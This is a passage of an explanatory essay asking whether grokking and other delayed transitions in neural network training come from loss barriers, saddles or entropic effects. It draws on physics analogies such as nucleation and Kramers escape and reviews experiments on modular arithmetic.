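In Dong's parity task, which is to determine whether the number of ones is odd, a network can take a long time to reach the solution even though the loss need not rise along the way. Whether other long delays involve a barrier depends on the shape of the loss landscape, which is the training loss viewed as a surface over all possible weight settings. With two weights, this would be an ordinary hilly surface with the loss as its height, but a real network's landscape has one horizontal direction for each of its many weights.

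Training moves downhill on the loss surface and can stall in a closed valley, where every way out first leads up, or at a saddle, where the surface is flat but at least one direction leads down. The loss curve shows a plateau and then a drop in both cases, but a data seed would act differently. It has to push the network over the barrier around a valley, so a seed that is too small has no effect. At a saddle, any push in a downhill direction shortens the plateau.

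### Noise as temperature

Each step of stochastic gradient descent subtracts the learning rate η times the gradient, which is the slope of the loss in every direction. Measured on a batch of B examples, the gradient has an error with variance σ²/B, where σ² is the variance for a single example. If the steps are small and the errors roughly Gaussian, the weights θ move like a particle in a liquid, sliding downhill while molecules knock it about:

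dθ = −∇L dt + √(2T) dW

Here ∇L is the true gradient, dW is a random kick, and the time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate η. The approximation in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (Wang and Zhu, 2026) gives the effective temperature T = ησ²/(2B), so doubling the learning rate raises T as much as halving the batch size B.

In 1940, the physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out how long such a particle takes to leave a valley. In one dimension, the mean time is

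τ = (2π/√(h₁h₂)) exp(ΔL/T)

where ΔL is the height of the barrier, and h₁ and h₂ are the curvatures of the loss at the bottom of the valley and at the top of the barrier. This Kramers–Arrhenius law has the same exponential as the nucleation rate, with T in place of kT.

Changing the batch size can reveal a barrier because the wait to cross it grows exponentially with its height divided by T. Doubling the batch size halves T, so the wait at a barrier that was ten times T becomes about 22,000 times longer. A network on an unobstructed slope needs about the same number of steps with either batch size.

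### A trap built on purpose

The most direct attempt to find this law in training is Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network had three layers and 170 weights. It was linear, meaning it only multiplied its input by three tables of weights in succession. The task contained two features, or independent relationships between inputs and outputs, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8. They added a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights, known as L2 regularisation, with its strength set by the number β.

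The penalty creates the barrier. Suppose that the network carries a feature through all three layers with the same weight w. It then reproduces the feature with strength w³, while the penalty grows as w². Compared with w = 0, the loss changes by

ΔL(w) = (3β/2)w² − sw³ + w⁶/2

where s is the strength of the feature in the data. For small w the last term hardly matters, and the other two have the same form as the free energy of a small crystal, with a cost that grows as the square and a gain that grows as the cube. The critical size is about β/s and the barrier about β³/(2s²), so β takes the place of the surface energy and s that of the driving force. The resemblance is only algebraic, because w measures the strength of a whole feature and not the size of a region. With two layers, the gain also grows as the square for small w, and there is no barrier.

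Ersoy and Wiesner compared three starting points for training at β = 0.32. From random weights, the network learned both features in about 10 epochs (passes through the training data). They next trained the network at β = 0.361, just above the value at which it loses the weaker feature, then lowered β to 0.32. The network had only one feature for about 5,500 epochs, then abruptly acquired the other. When they started from β = 0.43, at which the network loses both features, it took more than 7,000 epochs to regain one and more than 10,000 to regain both.

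They then measured how long training took to escape the one-feature state at five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005, with 50 runs at each. The logarithm of the average escape time rose almost linearly with 1/T (R² = 0.991), as the Kramers–Arrhenius law predicts. The slope gave an effective barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05, about fifty times the 0.003 they calculated for the easiest path.

The fit is good evidence that the wait depends steeply on the learning rate, but five points are too few to confirm that there is a barrier. A process with no barrier, whose duration doubled each time the learning rate was halved, would give an R² of about 0.91 at the same five values. Averages also can't show whether individual waits follow an exponential distribution.

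The gap between the two barriers is harder to explain. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute it to the many directions in which a network with 170 weights can move. But in their formula, this correction is proportional to the temperature T. Dividing it by T leaves a constant, which moves the straight line up or down without making it steeper, so the correction can't raise a barrier estimated from the slope. An error in the estimated noise strength could raise the barrier by rescaling the temperature axis.

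A more serious problem is that, with s = 0.8 and β = 0.32, the equations give a barrier of about 0.028, not 0.003. They also give the states with and without the weaker feature equal loss at β ≈ 0.295. Above that value, the state without it has lower loss, by about 0.02 at β = 0.32. The escape would then lead to a state with higher loss, and the barrier to returning would be only about 0.009. A figure caption in the paper gives β as 0.03 for these runs, and at that value the network with both features would clearly have lower loss. Until this discrepancy is resolved, the experiment shows a long wait that depends on the learning rate, but it does not firmly establish an escape from a metastable state to one with lower loss.

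Another experiment used only 25 training examples and β = 0.0025. The test error stayed high for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply towards the training error, which resembles grokking. However, the batch size was 64, so each batch would normally have contained all 25 examples. That would leave no random noise to carry the network over a barrier, so a slow but steady change would better explain this run.

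Ersoy and Wiesner created the trap deliberately in all these experiments by starting the network from weights that lacked a feature. The run that started from random weights never entered the trap. Their work therefore shows how a barrier might delay learning in a network already behind one, but not whether ordinary training ever puts a network there.

### Noise that fades with the loss

The strength of the noise varies during training, whereas the Kramers–Arrhenius law assumes that it is the same everywhere. If the loss is the average squared error, each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to the network's error on it. Once the network fits every example, these contributions vanish, and so does the noise. In *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021) derived that the variance of the noise near a minimum is proportional to the loss, and found this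 relationship late in the training of two image classifiers.

They concluded that escape depends on the ratio of the losses at the saddle and at the minimum, not on their difference. Their escape rate is proportional to

[L(saddle)/L(minimum)]^−(B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2)

where h is the curvature at the minimum along the way out and n is the number of directions in which the valley is steep. A network with zero loss on its training data never escapes by this route. Anyone who explains a delayed transition after perfect memorisation by noise must therefore name some other source of noise.

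To test the formula, Mori and colleagues trained a network with ten hidden units to sort handwritten digits into even and odd. They then continued training with noisier settings and recorded how long the loss took to rise to a chosen multiple of its starting value, averaging over 100 runs. The times followed a power law, with the predicted exponent if n was 9. Their measurements had suggested that n was about 10. For a learning rate of 0.01 and their batch size of 10, the formula gives an exponent of about 7, so doubling the ratio of the losses makes the time about 125 times longer. They timed only the rise in loss and did not observe the network crossing a barrier, because it is hard to tell when that happens.

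*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, concludes from this work that the Arrhenius analogy breaks down for stochastic gradient descent, and describes the escape rate as a power law in the learning rate. In the formula of Mori and colleagues, however, the learning rate is in the exponent. The logarithm of the wait is linear in B/η, as in the Kramers–Arrhenius law, and only the dependence on the losses differs. The straight line that Ersoy and Wiesner found is therefore consistent with both laws. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to vary the loss at the minimum while keeping the difference in height fixed.

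Escape times also depend on how the noise is modelled. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) cites work in which rare, very large kicks dominate, so the network leaves a valley in a single jump instead of climbing out gradually. The noise also affects which valley the network settles in. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) calculates escape rates for a landscape with one sharp and one flat valley, and finds that the noise of stochastic gradient descent favours the flat valley more strongly than uniform noise would.

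### Growth from a saddle

A saddle can produce an equally sudden change without noise or a barrier. The simplest example is a linear network with two layers and no penalty that has to learn one feature of strength s. If both layers carry the feature with weight w, the network reproduces it with strength a = w² and the loss is (s − a)²/2. Gradient descent then changes w at the rate w(s − a), and a at the rate

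da/dt = 2a(s − a)

At a = 0 nothing happens, because each layer is useless while the other passes nothing on. Any positive a, however small, grows. At first it grows exponentially, as e^(2st), and it levels off when it approaches s. Starting from a₀, it reaches half its final strength after a delay of about

ln(s/a₀)/(2s)

If a₀ is a millionth of s, this delay is 6.9/s, while the rise from 10% to 90% of the final strength takes 2.2/s. Reducing a₀ to a trillionth of s doubles the delay but doesn't change the duration of the rise. A smooth equation can therefore easily produce a long wait followed by a sudden rise.

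A data seed would have a modest, predictable effect here, with no critical size. If it made the starting strength ten times larger, the transition would come earlier by ln(10)/(2s), or about 1.15/s. If extra examples doubled s for a short time early in training, a would grow twice as fast while they were present, and the gain would remain after they were removed. Growth after the seed is removed therefore can't by itself show nucleation, since a saddle allows it for a seed of any size.

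The delay is also inversely proportional to s, so strong features appear before weak ones. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes how Saxe and colleagues showed this order in deep linear networks, where the loss falls in a series of steps.

Small changes to the network can turn a saddle into a barrier. Adding a penalty β to the two-layer network replaces s by s − β in the equation for a. The feature then grows only if s is larger than β, whatever its starting size. With three layers and no penalty, the delay is about 1/(s·a₀^(1/3)), so a tenfold larger starting size makes it about 2.2 times shorter, and there is still no critical size. The barrier that Ersoy and Wiesner studied appears only in networks with both a penalty and at least three layers. Most modern networks have many layers and some penalty of this kind, so they could have such barriers,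 but the barrier is very low when the penalty is weak.

Saddles can also be extremely flat. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs in pairs or small groups along the branches of a tree by multiplying and adding. These networks can compute parity, but gradient descent can't learn all parity functions efficiently.

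Furman and colleagues proved that, for any target a tree tensor network can represent exactly, every local minimum with the smallest possible weights for its output is also a global minimum. From any point that is not optimal, some path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever rising along the way. For parity with n inputs, however, the half-learned solution lies at a saddle of order at least n/2. With 20 inputs, moving a distance of 0.1 from this saddle lowers the loss by roughly 0.1¹⁰, or one part in ten billion. These results support interpreting the delay in Dong's parity task as a flat region rather than a barrier, although the proof covers tree tensor networks and not the transformers that Dong trained.

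### Paths between finished networks

Experiments on ordinary neural networks have found a result similar to the one proved for tree tensor networks. Researchers measure the barrier between two trained networks by gradually changing the weights of one into those of the other. The barrier is the highest loss along this path minus the average loss of the two networks. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applies this measure to large vision and language models. The barrier is often high on a straight line between independently trained networks. In 2018, Draxler and colleagues found curved paths along which the loss stayed low, which showed that low-loss regions that had seemed separate were connected.

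Later work has repeated this result in other networks. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports a high barrier on the straight line between two networks trained to solve physical equations, but none on a simple curve. Part of the straight-line barrier also comes from the arbitrary order of hidden units. Swapping two units along with their connections changes the weights but not the output, so two networks may differ mostly in this order. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) matched the parts of pairs of image-recognising transformers before comparing them, and the barrier on the straight line fell to zero. According to *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), sufficiently wide networks need no such matching, because averaging the weights of two networks gives one that performs as well as the originals. Barriers that shrink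 with width are the opposite of what the fully connected magnet would suggest.

These experiments do not rule out nucleation, because they connect networks that have all finished learning, whereas nucleation concerns the path from a network without an ability to one with it. Similarly, ice crystals may join easily once formed, even though the liquid had to cross a barrier to produce the first one. Testing for nucleation would require searching for low-loss paths between a network on its plateau and the same network after the transition.

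A low-loss path may still be hard to follow. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) connected pairs of image classifiers using a method from Draxler and colleagues. The method places a chain of intermediate networks between two classifiers and moves each one downhill in loss, as if elastic bands linked them. Loss along the path was often lower than at its ends, but curvature rose sharply in between, so the low-loss region narrowed toward the middle.

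Noise pushes a network out of such a narrow stretch. Random sideways kicks raise the loss more where the path is narrow, and on average the slope carries the network towards the wider parts. This acts like an additional loss proportional to T ln g, where g is the curvature across the path. Di Carlo and colleagues released networks partway along a path and moved them back towards it after every 15 steps. The networks drifted to the nearest end, even where the loss rose in that direction. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made them drift faster.

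The usual test for nucleation would not detect this entropic barrier, because the barrier's height is proportional to T. T therefore cancels in exp(ΔL/T), and more noise does not make the wait exponentially shorter. In the simplest model, each direction in which the curvature doubles multiplies the wait by √2, so a hundred such directions would multiply it by about 10¹⁵ at any noise level. A network could therefore be confined for a whole training run without a barrier in the loss and without the steep dependence on learning rate that Ersoy and Wiesner looked for.

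### Free energy without a clock

Nucleation theory combines a driving force with a barrier. Singular learning theory, a mathematical account of models in which many settings of the weights give the same output, supplies something like the driving force. It considers all possible weights and gives each setting a probability according to how well it fits n examples, as in Bayesian statistics. A region of the landscape can then have a high total probability because it fits the data closely or because it is large. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give the free energy that balances the two, leaving out smaller terms:

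F = nL + λ log n

L is the lowest average loss in the region, log is the natural logarithm, and λ is the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the solution constrains the weights. It is defined so that the volume of weight settings with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ when ε becomes small. In an ordinary bowl with d directions, λ is d/2. A direction along which the loss doesn't change adds nothing to λ, so flatter and simpler solutions have a lower λ. To estimate λ for a trained network, researchers randomly sample weights near the solution and measure how much the loss rises on average.

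The region with the lower free energy is more probable. For example, a simple solution might have a loss of 0.51 and λ = 20, and a more complex one a loss of 0.50 and λ = 50. With 15,000 examples, the simple solution has the lower free energy by about 138, which makes it e¹³⁸ times as probable. With 60,000 examples, the complex solution has the lower free energy by about 270. The two free energies are equal at about 31,000 examples. Both solutions exist throughout, but the preferred one changes abruptly as the data grow, as in a first-order transition.

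Changing the data can also move this point. If reweighting a few examples raised the advantage in loss from 0.010 to 0.011 without affecting λ, the two solutions would already be equal at about 28,000 examples. Unlike a seed crystal, such a data seed would change the driving force.

The theory describes which solution is more probable after n examples, but not how a network moves from one to the other over time. Applying it to training requires the further assumption that the solutions stochastic gradient descent tends to find change over time in the way the probabilities change with n. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call this assumption a hypothesis.

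The coefficient λ is still useful as an order parameter. In 2024, Hoogland and colleagues estimated it repeatedly while training small transformers, and used its plateaus and changes to divide training into stages. In the summary by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, small language models first learn which pairs of tokens tend to occur in sequence, then longer sequences, and then induction. A change in λ shows that the network has moved to a different kind of solution, but not whether it left a valley or slid off a saddle to get there.

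Wang and Zhu added time for an idealised case. They considered two separate regions with zero loss, one of which the network has to leave by crossing a barrier at a single ordinary saddle. Apart from a constant and a possible logarithmic factor, they proved that for small T the mean wait is proportional to

T^(λ − d/2) exp(ΔL/T)

where λ belongs to the region that the network leaves and d is the number of weights. A lower λ means a longer stay. At T = 0.001, lowering λ by one makes the wait about a thousand times longer without any change in the barrier. A network that has settled on a simple but wrong solution would thus be especially hard to dislodge. The proof assumes the barrier and also assumes noise of equal strength everywhere. In the account of Mori and colleagues, noise from batches disappears at zero loss, which is where both of these regions lie.

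### Three stages without a barrier

Several essays on online AI forums go further and equate the whole of training with crystallisation. In their account, many weak pattern detectors form by chance early on, like nuclei. The strongest then grow at the expense of the others, and finally the network rearranges itself and discards redundant parts. *Have You Tried Thinking About It As Crystals?* stresses that early structure serves as a template for what forms later. The best evidence for this view comes from warm-up and critical periods.

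Most large training runs use warm-up, which means starting with a low learning rate and raising it gradually. A chemist may similarly let nuclei form in a cool solution and then warm it to speed up their growth, since heating too early would dissolve the small nuclei. If the first useful structures in a network are equally fragile, the strong noise from a high initial learning rate would destroy them.

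Warm-up has a simpler explanation, though. In a valley with curvature h, each step at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. When η is larger than 2/h, each step overshoots further than the last and the loss explodes. With a curvature of 100, the limit is 0.02. This happens even without noise, when every batch contains the whole training set. Warm-up is also common with very large batches, where the noise is weak. An experiment could separate the two explanations by comparing runs with and without warm-up at a high learning rate, using batches large enough to remove nearly all the noise.

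A critical period is a stretch early in training that has a lasting effect. Di Carlo and colleagues repeated an experiment that trains a network for some epochs, copies it, and continues training each copy with the data in a different order. When they made the copies very early, there was a barrier on the straight line between the finished networks. Copies made somewhat later, though still early in training, ended in the same low-loss region. Training had by then determined which region the network would end in, much as the first stable crystal determines which crystal form grows.

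A saddle makes early differences permanent. Suppose two routes through a three-layer linear network can carry the same feature, of strength 1, and start with weights of 0.02 and 0.01 in every layer. Because each weight grows in proportion to its own square, the difference between the reciprocals of the two weights stays at 50 throughout training. The first weight ends near 1 and the second near 0.02. The first route starts eight times as strong as the second and finishes about 130,000 times as strong. With two layers, the ratio would not have changed. Adding a weak penalty at this point shrinks the second route towards zero. This small network therefore goes through all three stages that the essays describe (chance differences, growth and clean-up) without crossing a barrier and without any noise after its random start.

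## Grokking in modular arithmetic

Most of the debate about phase transitions in training concerns small transformers that learn to fill in an arithmetic table. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered that such networks can generalise long after they have memorised their training examples. In their most extreme case, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It fitted that half within 1,000 steps, showed almost no sign of generalising before step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to fill in the other half.

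In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) repeated the experiment with multiplication modulo 113, which keeps only the remainder after division by 113, so 9 × 27 = 243 becomes 17. The numbers from 1 to 112 form 12,544 ordered pairs. Nguyen trained a one-layer transformer on 3,763 of them, or 30%, and tested it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 9 comes after 8. Nguyen also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight by 0.1% at each step, though the gradient can offset this.

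The network memorised its training pairs by epoch 500. Its loss on the unseen test pairs stayed high until about epoch 9,000 and was close to zero by epoch 14,000, when it answered all of them correctly. The drop took up to 5,000 epochs, more than half as long as the period before it, but looks more sudden on the logarithmic time axis that researchers often use.

Every step used all 3,763 examples, so the gradient had no sampling noise. The network still left its memorised state, even though the run's effective temperature was zero.

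### Numbers on a circle

Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so multiplying two of them amounts to adding their exponents, which wrap round at 112 like the hours on a clock. For instance, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 17 modulo 113.

Nguyen's trained network does roughly this. It represents each number by a set of waves that depend on the exponent. If the two inputs have exponents α and β, a candidate answer with exponent γ receives a score of about

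score(γ) = Σ A_k cos(2πk(α + β − γ)/112)

where the sum runs over a few frequencies k, and A_k is the strength of each. At the correct answer, every cosine equals 1. At a wrong answer, the waves partly cancel. The network used the frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56. An answer whose exponent is off by 31 gets 0.998 from frequency 47, almost the full score, but −0.94 from frequency 2 and −1 from frequency 56.

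Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, had worked out the corresponding circuit for addition, which places the numbers on the circle instead of their exponents. For multiplication, earlier researchers had found no such structure and concluded that the network used all frequencies. Nguyen showed that they had arranged the numbers in the wrong sequence. When the numbers were sorted by exponent, 496 of the 512 hidden units responded mainly to one frequency, but in ordinary numerical order none did. An order parameter that measures the wrong structure can therefore stay near zero even after the right one has formed.

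### Progress before the jump

Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases: memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. The periodic circuit grows gradually while test performance is still poor. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that this growth is hard to see from test performance because the memorised solution adds noise that obscures the circuit's answers on unseen pairs. The test loss falls sharply only during cleanup, when the circuit is strong enough to compete with the memorised solution and the memorising parts shrink.

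Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, timed these phases in 30 transformers learning addition modulo 97 from 30% of the pairs. All 29 that generalised memorised their training pairs within 250 steps. They first reached 95% test accuracy, which Mehendale and Chopra call the onset, between steps 6,500 and 21,000.

Nanda and colleagues introduced two measures that track the circuit and the memorised solution separately. The restricted loss uses only the key frequencies in the network's output, so it falls as the circuit forms. The excluded loss uses everything else and rises as the memorised solution disappears. On average, the restricted loss had completed half its fall 1,966 steps before the onset, and the excluded loss had completed half its rise 1,026 steps before it. At 3,000 steps before the onset, test accuracy was 16%, but the restricted loss had fallen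 to 2.09. Random guessing among 97 answers would give a loss of 4.57.

Part of this lead comes from defining the onset as 95% accuracy, since accuracy begins to rise well before then. Computing the restricted loss also requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, so it is more useful for explaining a transition than for predicting one.

Measures that need no such knowledge can give false alarms. Mehendale and Chopra tested a measure of how closely the weights resemble single waves. It rose before nearly every onset of generalisation, but also in all seven transformers that never generalised and all five simpler networks trained on random answers. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, 2024) proposes synergy, the information that groups of units carry together but not separately. Synergy peaked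 early in networks that later generalised and stayed lower when weight decay was too strong for networks to generalise. Clauw and colleagues trained only five networks per setting and consider the result preliminary.

The circuit strengthens steadily over thousands of steps, which is evidence against a chance event just before the jump in accuracy. Features grow this way when a network leaves a saddle, but so does a crystal past its critical size, so steady growth does not rule out a barrier. If the network crossed one, it did so earlier, while the circuit was still weak.

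### How the wait depends on the training fraction

The training fraction, the share of the table that the network trains on, strongly affects how long the network takes to generalise. Power and colleagues measured this effect on a table that combines the 120 ways of ordering five objects. When the network trained on 25 to 30% of the table's 14,400 entries, removing one percentage point, or 144 entries, lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would make the wait five to eight times longer. The time needed to memorise the training entries hardly changed. When the network trained on a much larger share, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

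Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the dependence on dataset size by the size of the weights each solution needs. A memorising circuit needs larger weights for every example added to the training set, whereas a circuit that has learned the rule already handles new examples. Weight decay favours the circuit that needs smaller weights to give equally confident answers. They therefore predict a critical dataset size, below which memorisation needs smaller weights and above which the rule does. They confirmed that the weights each circuit needs depend on dataset size in this way by training networks that contained almost only one kind of circuit.

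In this account, the critical dataset size corresponds to saturation, and the difference in efficiency between memorising and generalising corresponds to the driving force. A crystal dissolves when its solution is diluted below saturation, and the comparison led to the successful prediction that a network would similarly stop generalising if its dataset became too small. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole table for addition modulo 113, then continued training on a small part of it. When too few examples remained, the networks went back to memorising and lost nearly all their accuracy on the other pairs, an effect the researchers call ungrokking.

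The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the accuracy that remained. Yet Power and colleagues found that adding weight decay more than halved the data a network needed to generalise within 100,000 steps. Both results can hold if stronger weight decay makes networks generalise sooner without changing the critical dataset size. Weight decay cannot fully explain grokking, because Power and colleagues also saw it in a million-step run without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself also favours the more efficient circuit, though less strongly.

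The minimum amount of data needed for grokking depends on how long the network is trained. Opus and Lu (2026), in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, trained 16 networks at each of three training-data fractions for up to 40,000 epochs. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks for far longer, using 1,500 to 2,050 examples, or 12 to 16% of the pairs.

| Experiment | Training fraction | Length of training | Networks that generalised |
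|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Lu, addition modulo 113 | 25% | 40,000 epochs | 0 of 16 |
| Same | 30% | up to 40,000 epochs | 11 of 16 |
| Same | 40% | up to 27,000 epochs | 16 of 16 |
| Mehendale and Chopra, addition modulo 97 | 30% | 25,000 steps | 29 of 30 |
| Varma and colleagues, addition modulo 113 | 12–16% | millions of epochs | some of 200 |

Opus and Lu changed both the fraction of pairs and which pairs they used, so the choice of pairs may account for part of their result. In Varma and colleagues' experiment, many networks stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalised fully, and at least six had still not moved past it by the end.

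The training fraction therefore acts partly like supersaturation. It determines which state is better, and the wait grows as the fraction approaches the point where the two states are equally good. A longer wait is not enough to show a barrier, because a weaker driving force also lengthens the delay at a saddle. In the two-layer linear network, that delay is inversely proportional to the driving force. If the driving force were proportional to the number of examples above a critical fraction of 12%, going from 40% to 30% would make such a delay about 1.6 times as long. Opus and Lu's runs became more than three times as long on average, even with the five unfinished runs counted as ending at the limit. Either the delay depends more steeply on the driving force than it does at this simple saddle, or the driving force is not proportional to the number of examples above the critical fraction.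 Varma and colleagues list the steep rise among the questions their theory leaves open.

Unlike supersaturation, the training fraction also changes the loss landscape, because each new pair constrains the weights, as each measurement constrains the signal in compressed sensing.

### A first-order transition

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, give the most developed argument that grokking is a first-order transition. They calculated which weights are most probable when a network trains under constant random noise until it reaches equilibrium. They did this for two networks, one that learns modular addition and one that learns a function whose linear part and smaller cubic part both depend on a single direction in the input.

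For the second network, the order parameter is the overlap between a hidden unit's weights and that direction. The outcome depends on the combination

u = n²σ_a²/(σ⁴dN)

where n is the number of examples, d the number of inputs, N the number of hidden units, σ² the strength of the noise, and σ_a² the scale of the output weights. When u is small, the free energy has one valley, at zero overlap. At about u = 30, valleys near overlaps of 1 and −1 become equally deep, and some units move into them.

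Over a range of u beyond this point, the valleys stay equally deep and both kinds of unit coexist. Each specialised unit reduces the remaining error, and with it the benefit of specialising another. Rubin and colleagues call this coexistence the mixed phase and compare the specialised units to droplets, although these droplets have no position in space. When water vapour is compressed in a closed container, each droplet that forms similarly lowers the pressure, which makes the remaining vapour less likely to condense. They checked the calculation by training 200 networks of each size. The cubic part appeared near the predicted noise strength, and more abruptly in larger networks.

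The barrier in the Curie–Weiss magnet grows with the size of the system. The mixed phase suggests a way around this difficulty, because a single hidden unit can change state, and for a given value of u its free energy grows with the number of inputs, not the number of units. One hidden unit could then be a nucleus, and a wider network would have more places for a nucleus to form. This is an inference from an equilibrium theory, and nobody has shown that units cross such barriers during ordinary training.

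The theory describes how features appear suddenly as data increase or noise decreases, but it does not predict how long a network takes to generalise after memorising its training data. Its approximation also treats the data as continuous, which removes the difference between training and test performance.

### Relaxation without a barrier

In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) argue that grokking is a form of glass relaxation. A glass forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to arrange themselves, and it then relaxes slowly towards a more stable arrangement. In the paper's account, training loss corresponds to energy, and memorisation lowers it so fast that the network ends up in an atypical state, where the gradients are tiny and further change is slow.

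They tested this by estimating the entropy of a one-layer transformer trained on half of the addition table modulo 67. Here, entropy is the logarithm of the volume of weight settings with a given training loss and test accuracy. Their sampling method pushes the weights away from combinations of loss and accuracy it has already visited, so it also reaches rare ones. Mapping the entropy for this task took about 6,000 GPU hours.

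The map showed no dip in entropy between the memorising and generalising states, and the training loss did not have to rise between them either. The most typical test accuracy also changed continuously with the training loss, whereas a first-order transition would produce a jump. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the memorised state is not metastable. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) builds on the same account, in which generalising states are accessible and far more numerous, but ordinary training stays among the rare memorising states for a long time.

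The map is strong evidence against a large barrier in loss and accuracy. It is weaker evidence about the weights, because two networks can have the same loss and accuracy but very different weights, and a map of volumes does not show whether a path connects them or how narrow it is. The map also covers a case where the network generalises quickly, since ordinary training on this half of the table took only about 2,000 steps to do so. Mapping the same network trained on 25 or 30% of the table would be a harder test.

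Zhang and colleagues also mapped x³ + xy² + y, a formula on which Power and colleagues never saw a network generalise, even when it trained on 95% of the table. At low training loss, the most typical states still failed on unseen pairs. This suggests that these networks have no better state to reach within the range of weights sampled, so a data seed would not help them generalise.

*How to explain grokking* (2024) gives a related account, in which the network wanders at random along a region of zero loss until it reaches a wide valley. The number of steps a random walk needs grows as the square of the distance, so the paper predicts that grokking takes roughly the square of the memorisation time. This matches the results of Power and colleagues, whose network memorised in 1,000 steps and generalised after one million. It doesn't match Nguyen's run, where memorisation took 500 steps and the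 prediction would be 250,000, but the network needed at most 14,000. Training on all examples at once also provides no randomness for such a walk.

### The finite-size test

Physicists identify a phase transition by studying systems of several sizes. Any finite system changes smoothly, but near a true transition the change becomes sharper as the system grows. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026), Bi, Zhang and colleagues applied this method to modular addition, with the modulus p as the size. Their order parameter m measures how strongly the network's internal activity concentrates in its five leading directions. They trained 50 networks for each combination of modulus and training fraction, first with 13 moduli from 53 to 251, then with six from 149 to 397 and more closely spaced fractions.

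For each combination, they computed a ratio of averages over the 50 networks, similar to one that physicists call the Binder cumulant:

U₄ = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²)

At a true transition, curves of U₄ for different sizes should cross at the same point. They crossed near a training fraction of 0.39 in the first set and 0.42 in the second. The differences between networks at the transition also grew with p, and a statistical comparison strongly favoured continued growth over a simple curve that flattens. Bi and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that the change is smooth and equally gradual at every size.

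The results do not establish whether the transition is first-order or continuous. In the second set, the lowest values of U₄ became negative for the largest moduli, which can happen at a first-order transition. But two states coexist at such a transition, so the networks' values of m should also form two groups, and they formed only one.

The limit on training length may explain part of the result. Each network trained for at most 40,000 steps, with 512 examples per step. At a fraction of 0.4, this is well over 10,000 passes through the training data for the smallest modulus, but only about 325 for the largest. A network that would have generalised after the limit is counted as not generalising. Since Varma and colleagues saw networks generalise with 12 to 16% of the pairs, the crossing near 40% probably depends on the network and how long it trains as well as the task. Longer runs would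 show whether the crossing moves.

The competing accounts also conflict less directly than their titles suggest. Rubin et al. and Bi et al. ask how the final state depends on the amount of data, while Zhang et al. ask what separates two states when the data stay the same. The finite-size test supports a sharp change in the final state as the amount of data varies, but it does not show that a barrier causes the delay.

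### Compression comes late

A network that has generalised is simpler than one that has memorised. Mehendale and Chopra asked whether this simplification causes grokking. They measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions that a weight matrix uses. A matrix that uses k directions equally and no others has an effective rank of k.

The effective rank of the table that feeds the hidden units fell most steeply about 900 steps after the onset, whether the onset came early or late. Between step 4,000 and the end of training, it fell by about 60% in networks that generalised but by only 15 to 23% in those that never did. Mehendale and Chopra also counted how many directions each table needs to keep the network's outputs within 10% of their original values, and this measure changed earlier. The count fell from 27–53, at 3,000 steps before the onset, to 8–13 in the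 finished networks. They call this narrowing subspace crystallization. The final count is consistent with the circuit, which uses about four frequencies and needs two directions for each, a sine and a cosine.

They then limited the rank from the start by writing a table as the product of two smaller ones. This change alone delayed the average onset from step 10,500 to step 14,100, so they compared each limit with a product of full rank. Limiting the table that feeds the hidden units to 32 directions barely changed the average onset, which was step 14,350. With a limit of 16, only three of five networks generalised, at about step 16,400 on average, although the finished circuit needs only about 13 directions. Limits on the table that represents the input numbers stopped 15 of 20 networks from generalising within the training budget. With five networks per setting, the differences in average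 onset are uncertain, but the many failures are clear evidence that low rank does not help.

Low rank is therefore a result of grokking, and spare directions may help a network find the right frequencies even though the finished circuit does not use them. Restricting a network to a few directions makes it as compact as the finished circuit but does not give it the circuit's frequencies. As with the clusters in simulated liquids, structure matters as well as size. Narrowing is not essential for generalisation, since a simpler network that Mehendale and Chopra trained with squared error generalised while still needing about 122 of its 128 directions.

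### Grokking and the five tests

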